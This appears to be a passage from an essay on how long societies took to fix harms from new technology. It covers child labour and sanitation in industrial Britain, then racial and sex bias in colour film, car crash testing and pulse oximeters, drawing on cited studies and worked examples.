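Davenport also notes that towns had been far less healthy a century earlier. In the mid-eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies born in London died before their first birthday, compared with about 235 in Liverpool and Manchester around 1840. Towns had become much healthier by 1820, but then stopped improving for half a century.

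Small children also began to die more often in places without factories, such as rural Devon. Davenport blames the rise largely on a more dangerous form of scarlet fever. Szreter and Mooney (2020), in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends*, replied that the disease became a major killer at least a decade too late to explain the turning points in mortality.

Scarlet fever probably can't explain the whole recovery either. In the 1860s it caused about 15% of deaths at ages one to four in England and Wales. In Manchester in that decade, 242 of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday died before their fifth. By the 1880s the figure had fallen to 184. If scarlet fever caused the same share of deaths there as nationally, eliminating it would have lowered the 1860s figure only to about 206.

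Evidence from adult height is more doubtful. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used military records to estimate that men born in the 1840s grew up shorter than those born just before them, which would fit an unhealthy childhood. But the army recruited volunteers, and taller, healthier men may have stayed away when civilian jobs improved. That would make recruits shorter even if the population's average height hadn't fallen.

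### Children at work

*Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (Humphries, 2010) draws on more than 600 working men's autobiographies and finds an upsurge in child labour between 1790 and 1850. On average, the men born during industrialisation had started work before the age of ten. The historians Carolyn Tuttle and Simone Wegge, quoted in *Quotation of the Day* (2024) on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, say the number of child workers peaked in the 1830s.

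Official figures understate child labour. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) compared the 1851 census with the records of two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire. It traced 184 of the firms' workers aged 8 to 12 in the census, which listed only 116 of them as having a job and almost all the others as "scholars". According to the census, about 15% of children that age worked. If it missed a third of working children in every trade, the true figure was about 22%.

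Cotton employed only about 7% of the working children in the census. Far more worked on farms or as servants, sellers and messengers, and the early factory laws didn't cover them.

### The factory laws

Parliament limited the hours of workhouse apprentices in cotton and woollen mills in 1802 and extended protection to other cotton-mill children in 1819. You and Tertzakian report that hardly anyone enforced either law.

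The 1833 Factory Act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. Children aged 9 to 12 could work at most 9 hours a day and 48 a week, and had to attend school for two hours a day. Parliament created professional inspectors to enforce this, but at first there were only four for the whole country. Doctors certified children's ages largely by looking at them, since England didn't register births nationally until 1837. Silk mills, which used the highest proportion of children, were exempt from most of the rules.

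An 1844 law cut younger children's working hours to six and a half a day and required three hours of school, but it lowered the minimum working age to eight. It also made mills keep the attendance records that later exposed the gaps in the census.

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women and 13- to 17-year-olds in textile mills to ten hours of work a day. Some owners evaded the limit by keeping the mill open for up to 15 hours and staggering people's breaks, so an inspector couldn't tell how long anyone had worked. A court allowed this in 1850. Parliament responded by fixing when the working day could start and end, though it conceded an extra half-hour of work on weekdays. Men's hours fell too in many mills, because owners couldn't run the machines without the women and teenagers.

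### Was child labour already falling?

The main argument against crediting these laws is that mills were already relying less on children. In a 1788 survey of 143 water-powered mills, two thirds of the workers on powered machines were children. In an 1835 survey of 982 mills, 43% of workers were under 18. The surveys define children differently and cover different mills, but the fall looks too large for those differences to explain all of it.

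Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) notes that inspectors began enforcing the 1833 law only after the 1835 count. Steam power probably helped reduce child labour, because the proportion of children was at least 50% higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) repeats Nardinelli's conclusion that new technology reduced employers' demand for children, while higher incomes made parents less willing to send them.

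You and Tertzakian agree that the early laws had a limited effect, but doubt that machinery solved the problem quickly. Quarry Bank installed power looms in 1836 and self-acting spinning machines in 1838, both close to the best available. It still employed 34 children under 13 in the census week of 1851. These two firms may not be typical, since they were unusually large and recruited whole families.

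Child employment in textile mills rose in 1874. A law that year raised the minimum age to ten but exempted children who had already started, so many families sent theirs to work early. Compulsory schooling spread over the same decade, and by 1881 the census recorded hardly any workers under ten. Economic growth and machinery probably explain much of the long decline in child labour, but the rush to start children before the 1874 law applied suggests that many families would have kept sending eight- and nine-year-olds to the mills without it.

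### Sewers, votes and unions

In 1842 the civil servant Edwin Chadwick published a report linking disease among the poor to filth and bad drainage. The Public Health Act of 1848 let towns set up local boards of health to build sewers and supply water. A national board could impose a local board on any town where more than 23 people in 1,000 died each year. Around 1840 the death rate in the urban part of Manchester was 35 in 1,000. But most towns could choose whether to act, and in Szreter's account local taxpayers in the new industrial towns preferred low taxes. Parliament abolished the national board in 1858.

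The Public Health Act of 1875 made sanitation a duty for local authorities, where it had been a choice. They had to drain their districts and appoint a medical officer, and the central government could order a negligent authority to do the work. In *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022) found that death rates after 1880 fell further in towns that had invested more in sewers. They also found that before 1880, investment in water supplies was associated with fewer deaths among infants and children.

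Working-class men gained political power in the years between these two laws. The Reform Act of 1832 had left most of them without a vote. The 1867 Act roughly doubled the electorate and gave the vote to most male householders in towns. The secret ballot, introduced in 1872, stopped employers from checking how their workers voted. Farm workers did not get the vote until 1884, and women did not get it until 1918.

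Unions had been legal since 1824, but courts could still punish strikers severely. Laws of 1871 and 1875 protected union funds, legalised peaceful picketing and stopped courts from jailing workers for breaking their contracts. In *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013), Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that wages then rose more in counties where employers had prosecuted more workers. This is good evidence that legal power affected pay, although average wages had already been rising for more than thirty years.

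### How long repair took, and who paid

| Harm | Early public evidence | Law that required a remedy | Clear improvement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children under ten in factories | 1816 | 1874 | By 1881 | About 60 years |
| Early deaths in large towns | 1842 | 1875 | 1870s | About 30 years |
| Wages lagging behind output | 1845 | None | 1840s | About 40 years from the start of the lag |

In 1816, the factory owner Robert Owen told a parliamentary committee that employing children under ten harmed the children and didn't benefit the owners, according to *A History of Western Society*. Parliament took 58 years to adopt his age limit.

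Poor people suffered most of the harm from the delay. Around 1840, about 164,000 people lived in the urban part of Manchester, and their death rate was 35 per 1,000 a year. If it had been 21 per 1,000, as in the neighbouring rural districts, about 2,300 fewer of them would have died each year. Drains couldn't have prevented all of these deaths, but the number gives an idea of the harm done by thirty years of delay.

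Poor families also paid for some of the remedies. At Quarry Bank, a child on short hours earned 1 shilling and 3 pence a week, half the starting wage for full-time work. The benefits also reached the poor last. A London medical officer's report in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse* compares figures for two rich districts, taken nearly sixty years apart, and for two poor districts over a similar interval. Men's life expectancy at birth was 13.4 years higher in the later rich district than in the earlier one, but only 5.5 years higher in the later poor district than in the earlier one.

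Growth explains the recovery in wages better than politics does, because wages began to recover about 25 years before the 1867 Reform Act gave many working men in towns the vote. But politics better explains why life expectancy rose in large towns. It didn't improve until towns spent heavily on water and sewers, even though real earnings rose by about 22% between 1840 and 1860. Growth helped to pay for those works but hadn't led towns to build them.

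The political explanation doesn't fully account for the laws of 1833, 1847 and 1848, which Parliament passed when hardly any workers could vote. Workers campaigned hard for shorter hours, and many landowners in Parliament had little to lose from restricting cotton mills. So people without votes could win some protection if they had powerful allies, but the stronger health and union laws came after 1867.

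The case also suggests that delay makes repair more expensive. Builders put up the industrial towns as cheaply as possible, and authorities later had to lay sewers under streets where people already lived.

Britain's industrial history gives little reason to expect that society will use the time slow adoption allows to address harms. The first water-powered cotton mill opened in 1771, and Crafts estimates that steam power added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830. Parliament did not appoint a factory inspector until 1833, 62 years after the mill opened.

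## Biased cameras, cars and medical devices: how long repair took

A biased hiring filter does a different kind of harm from the low pay, long hours and bad drains of industrial towns, because it works well for some people and badly for others. Colour film, cars and pulse oximeters (clips that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood) have all had this fault, because their makers designed or tested them mainly with white people or men in mind. Each fault lasted for years or decades after people first reported it.

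### Colour film

From the 1950s on, parents complained that school photographs showed white children clearly but failed to show the features of darker-skinned children beside them. The photographer Adam Broomberg, quoted by Priceonomics, said a Black child could vanish “except for the whites of his eyes and teeth”. Nobody seems to have measured the error, so the evidence comes from complaints and interviews with people in the industry.

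Part of the trouble was that film can record only a limited range of brightness, so an exposure that suited a pale face left little detail in a dark one. Printing could make this worse. 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards* explains that Kodak supplied printers to many photo labs, along with a reference card that had colour swatches and a picture of a white employee, Shirley Page. A technician printed a supplied negative of the same picture and adjusted the machine until the print matched the card. A lab could match the card perfectly and still print dark skin badly, because the card didn't include any.

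Lorna Roth, a communications scholar at Concordia University in Canada, argued in a 2009 paper, *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, that Kodak and its competitors could have made film more sensitive to yellow, brown and reddish skin from the start if they had recognised the need. In her account, Kodak improved its film in the 1970s after companies that sold dark wood and chocolate wanted more detailed pictures of their products, and better photographs of Black people were largely a side effect.

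Market demand led to this repair, as the growth view would predict, but the demand came from advertisers. Parents, who were also customers, had been asking for about twenty years. Presumably a family with one bad school photograph mattered less to Kodak than a company that bought a lot of advertising photography.

The improvement was also incomplete. Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016) recounts a 1995 conversation with a man who had bought a Kodak photo lab. Whatever settings he tried, dark skin came out muddy, ashen or almost black. Around that time Kodak introduced a card showing a Black, a white and an Asian woman, but many labs never used it because digital photography was starting to replace film. The problem continued with digital images. The facial analysis programs later audited in *Gender Shades* made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women.

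### Cars designed around an average man

In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. About 5.5 people died on American roads that year for every 100 million miles driven, compared with about 1.3 in 2023. The law doesn't account for all of the decline, since the death rate had already been falling for decades, and roads, emergency medicine and habits such as wearing a seat belt also improved.

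To test whether a car meets a standard, engineers need a dummy of a particular size, usually one that represents an average man. Manufacturers adjust belts, seats and airbags until that dummy comes through the crash well.

American rules required cars to protect an average-sized male dummy without a seat belt in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, so manufacturers made airbags that inflated with great force. In the 1990s some of these airbags killed people in crashes they would otherwise have survived. Most of the dead were children, but some were short women who sat close to the steering wheel. Congress ordered safer airbags in 1998, and a rule in 2000 required manufacturers to test them with a small female dummy as well. The deaths were few compared with all road deaths, but investigators could easily identify the cause.

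A more general difference in protection was harder to see. Men and women have different kinds of crashes, so counting deaths doesn't reveal how well a car protects each sex. Researchers get round this by comparing drivers with their own passengers. Suppose 100 male drivers die in one set of crashes, and so do 100 of their passengers, all 40-year-old men. In another set, 120 female drivers die, along with 100 passengers of the same kind. Because the passengers act as a gauge of how severe the crashes were, the women's risk of death is

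(120 ÷ 100) ÷ (100 ÷ 100) = 1.2 times the men's.

Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, used this method in 1988 and estimated that women between about 15 and 45 were roughly 25% more likely than men to die from the same impact. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) applied it to American crashes from 1975 to 2020, matching people by age, seat, type of vehicle, seat belt use and whether an airbag had inflated. Women in their twenties to forties were still about 20% more likely than men to die.

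Studies of injuries found larger gaps. In 2011 Dipan Bose and colleagues estimated that a woman driving with a seat belt had 47% higher odds of severe injury than a man in a comparable crash. In 2019 Jason Forman and colleagues estimated that women had 73% higher odds in frontal crashes. If 2% of men were seriously injured, about 2.9% of women would be under the first estimate and 3.4% under the second.

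*Applying a Health Equity Lens to Work-Related Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that women have a higher risk of serious injury in crashes than men, even after accounting for age, height, body mass, crash force and the car's model year. It attributes this to safety features designed for men and tests that use a male dummy. But the dummy may not explain the whole gap, since women also tend to drive smaller cars. In 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found that much of the gap disappeared when it compared similar crashes, though women still had a higher risk of leg injuries.

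The gap between women's and men's risk of dying in a crash is much smaller in newer cars. *Sex-related disparities in vehicle crash injury and hemodynamics* cites an estimate by Atwood and colleagues that women in the front seats of cars with the latest safety equipment are on average 2.9% more likely to die than men, though this varies with age. The same researchers estimated a difference of about 18% for models built up to 2009. Suppose a type of crash used to kill 10 in every 1,000 men and now kills 3. The number of extra deaths per 1,000 women would have fallen from 1.8 to about 0.09.

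This is good evidence that general technical progress can narrow a gap, because most of the crash tests still used a male dummy. But tests with the small female dummy had also become more common, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Progress on deaths doesn't guarantee progress on injuries. Whiplash, a soft-tissue neck injury, is the most common disabling injury to people in cars, and most car models protect men from it better than women. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) tested two seats, from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, which had protected men and women differently in real crashes. At 16 kilometres an hour, dummies of an average woman and an average man moved noticeably differently, so a test with one can't replace a test with the other. Two seats are a small sample, but Svensson describes the study, published sixty years after the American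 safety law, as the first in the world to use average-sized dummies of both sexes and link the results to real injuries.

In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation unveiled a more advanced female crash-test dummy, the THOR-05F, with a body shape closer to a real woman's, but it still had to finish a rule before it could use the dummy in its safety ratings. *America needs fat dummies* (2026), a podcast episode on car safety, reported in September that federal tests still relied on a 5-foot-9, 170-pound male dummy. The new dummy represents a woman smaller than about 95% of American women.

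### Why pulse oximeters misread dark skin

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs more red light when it isn't carrying oxygen, so the device can estimate oxygen from how much of each colour gets through. It must also ignore everything in the finger that isn't arterial blood. It does this by looking only at the part of the signal that changes with each heartbeat, and dividing that by the steady part:

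*R* = (red pulse ÷ steady red light) ÷ (infrared pulse ÷ steady infrared light)

The device then converts *R* into oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Manufacturers work out the conversion by lowering volunteers' oxygen and comparing *R* with blood samples. A common textbook approximation is

saturation = 110 − 25 × *R*

If the red and infrared pulses are both 2% of the steady light, *R* is 1 and the estimated saturation is 85%.

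The division doesn't completely cancel the effect of skin, even though skin absorbs about the same amount of light throughout a heartbeat. A red light-emitting diode emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter ones more. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on pigs with both light and dark patches of skin. The same blood flows beneath both, which rules out most other explanations for a difference. The red signal responded less to changes in oxygen under dark skin.

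If pigment weakened the red pulse in the example by 4%, *R* would fall to 0.96 and the estimate would rise to 86%, overstating the patient's oxygen level. A manufacturer could at least reduce this error by calibrating its device with enough dark-skinned volunteers.

### Thirty years of warnings

Pulse oximeters came into use in the 1980s, and by 1987 a study had found them less accurate for patients with darker skin. *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*, a commentary on biased medical devices, cites that study and traces doubts about such measurements back to the 1970s. In 1990 Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin studied patients on ventilators. Doctors at the time could aim for a reading of 92% in the belief that it was safe. Jubran and Tobin found that this target ensured a safe level of oxygen in 91.7% of white patients but only half of Black patients.

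They suspected that manufacturers had calibrated the devices mostly on white people, and recommended collecting data from Black patients. In *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (2022), Tobin and Jubran wrote that, 31 years later, they knew of no manufacturer that had tried to adjust its algorithm. They couldn't check because the algorithms are trade secrets.

Further evidence led to little change. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* describes a later laboratory study in which devices from three common brands overestimated low oxygen levels. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale in the United States, recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on at least ten people, two of whom, according to MedTech Dive, were supposed to have dark skin. Two people are far too few to measure a difference between groups, and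 manufacturers were free to ignore the recommendation. Sleep Review reported that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 words relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance.

Doctors could easily overlook the error at the bedside, because they use an oximeter partly to avoid taking blood from an artery, which is painful. A patient with a reassuring reading may therefore never have the blood test that would reveal the error. Employers likewise learn little about the people a hiring filter rejects.

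### What changed in 2020

In December 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. They looked at readings between 92% and 96%, which doctors would usually find acceptable, and counted how often the blood sample showed a saturation below 88%:

| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 11.7% (88 of 749) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
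| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 17.0% (160 of 939) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

In both sets of records, the rate was nearly three times as high for Black patients. The larger set was about five years old, and hospitals had collected the readings during ordinary care, so researchers could have found this disparity before the pandemic without recruiting volunteers.

The study got far more attention than earlier ones. COVID-19 had made oximeters common in homes, doctors were using them to decide whom to admit to hospital, and there were protests over racism that year. These circumstances probably explain the attention better than the new data do, because the finding was already thirty years old.

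The number of patients harmed by the error is less certain. A 2024 review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that oximeters probably miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, but that there was insufficient evidence on what happens to those patients. Patients with undetected low oxygen fared worse than others, but this may be because oxygen is harder to measure in very ill people.

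Britain's health minister, Sajid Javid, publicised the problem in November 2021, and the country's main public funder of health research paid for a new study. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeter models that the National Health Service (NHS) had given to COVID patients to use at home. They took 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 people in 24 intensive care units. They measured skin colour with an instrument, whereas earlier researchers had often used race as a stand-in.

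On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. Even a small error matters near a cut-off, and the NHS had told people at home to seek help when their reading was 94% or lower. When true saturation was 92% or less, the device model with the largest gap read above 94% in 62.2% of measurements from patients with dark skin and 26.9% of those from patients with light skin. False alarms were more common for patients with light skin.

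The patients were very ill and on ventilators, so the rates might be different for patients at home. Martin and colleagues didn't test the more expensive monitors that hospitals use. But the bias was still present in devices a government had handed out to the public more than three decades after Jubran and Tobin's study.

### The regulator's slow response

The timeline in the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* begins with a safety warning in 2021, followed by an expert meeting in 2022, a discussion paper in 2023, another meeting in 2024 and draft guidance in January 2025. The draft recommends tests on at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin tone groups. Undark (2025) reported that manufacturers could submit data on devices already for sale, and that the FDA intended to review it within 30 days and publish a list of the devices that passed.

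Michael Lipnick and other researchers called the FDA's draft pulse oximeter guidelines a great step forward but warned that they could have unintended consequences unless the agency refined them (Medical Brief, *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*).

The FDA has not finished its oximeter guidance. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the guidance on a list of documents "under construction", below those the agency planned to publish that year. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it had moved up to the second tier of priorities for fiscal 2027, for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. Guidance on AI-enabled devices was in the top tier. This looks like relative displacement at a regulator, but there's no evidence that work on AI caused the delay. The oximeter guidance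 had already taken years, and Undark reports that researchers feared losing their funding because of President Trump's campaign against diversity programmes.

The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* describes its contents as nonbinding recommendations, so even the final version won't bind anyone.

Some manufacturers haven't waited for it. In 2026 the FDA cleared a new Medtronic processor, which the company says it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in July the FDA cleared a Philips sensor with an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That figure covers everyone tested, so it could hide a gap between groups, as the overall accuracy of face recognition can. The new devices may be much fairer than the old ones, but hospitals need separate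 results for each group to know whether they are.

They also need to buy the devices, and until they replace the old ones the improvement won't reach every patient.

The oximeter's history counts against the slow-adoption view. Researchers reported this fault within a few years of the device's introduction, but manufacturers and regulators left it unfixed while hospitals came to depend on the device.

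### Do gaps close as a technology spreads?

A more hopeful account of such delays comes from public health. In 2000 the Brazilian epidemiologist Cesar Victora and colleagues proposed the inverse equity hypothesis, that new health measures reach richer people first. The gap between rich and poor therefore widens at first, then narrows once the rich have little left to gain and the measure reaches the poor. They supported the idea with data on child health in Brazil, where some gaps widened and others narrowed while the health of both rich and poor children improved.

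The pattern can arise even if poor families follow exactly the same path as rich ones, only later. Suppose the use of a new vaccine among rich families rises from 10% to 50%, 90% and 98% at five-year intervals, while poor families are always one step behind:

| Year | Rich families | Poor families | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 8 |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 40 |
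| 15 | 98% | 90% | 8 |

After fifteen years, nearly everyone would be vaccinated and the gap would have returned to its original size. But someone who looked only at the first five years would conclude that the vaccine was making inequality much worse.

In 2018 Victora and another group of colleagues tested the hypothesis on 286 national surveys from low- and middle-income countries, using the share of births that took place in a hospital or other health facility. As the hypothesis predicts, the gap between the richest and poorest fifths of families was widest where about half of all births took place in a health facility.

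Some of that result is arithmetic. The gap can't be large when very few or nearly all of a country's births take place in health facilities. If only 5% do, for example, the share among the richest fifth can't be more than 25%. The stronger evidence is that the richest fifth was well ahead of everyone else in countries where few births took place in facilities, while the poorest fifth was well behind everyone else once the national figure passed about 60%.

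Births may not be typical of other health measures. *Analyses of inequalities in RMNCH*, which draws on up to 349 surveys of maternal and child health, identifies them as especially unequal. Vaccination might spread more evenly because health workers can take it to people's villages.

A gap will not necessarily close. In Nigeria, in both 2008 and 2018, roughly four in five births among the richest fifth took place in a health facility, compared with about one in ten among the poorest fifth. In the United States, university graduates gave up smoking much faster than other people after an official health warning in 1964. Six decades later, people who never finished high school still smoke at several times the rate of graduates.

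The hypothesis also concerns access, which is only part of the problem with a biased product. When the NHS gave out oximeters for home use, patients of every colour could have one, but the devices still missed low oxygen more often in people with dark skin. Giving out more of them would not have narrowed that gap. Similarly, wider use of a hiring filter doesn't help the qualified women it wrongly rejects, who need a better filter.

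### How long repair took, and what prompted it

The table shows the delay between the first clear report of each fault and the first substantial remedy, which was partial in every case.

| Product | Fault reported | First substantial remedy | Delay | What prompted it | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour film | 1950s | Better film in the 1970s | About 20 years | Companies that sold dark wood and chocolate | Reference cards showing only white women until the mid-1990s |
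| Cars | 1988 | A rule in 2000 requiring airbag tests with a small female dummy | 12 years | Deaths from airbags, then an order from Congress | More injuries among women, and no average-sized female dummy in federal tests |
| Pulse oximeters | 1987 | New devices cleared in 2026 | 39 years | A study of hospital records during a pandemic | Unfinished guidance, and older devices still in use |

The dates are debatable because they depend on what counts as a remedy. Counting the 2013 guidance as a remedy for oximeters shortens that delay from 39 years to 26, and if the standard for cars is equal protection for women, the delay hasn't ended.

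These three products are also not a fair sample. Their delays average about 24 years, but that leaves out faults that nobody has repaired, such as the shortage of people with African ancestry in genetic studies. There may be others that nobody has measured. If two unrepaired faults had already lasted 50 years each, including them would raise the average to at least 34 years, and it would rise every year until someone fixed them. The sample also leaves out faults that engineers corrected before launch, which could make the average too high.
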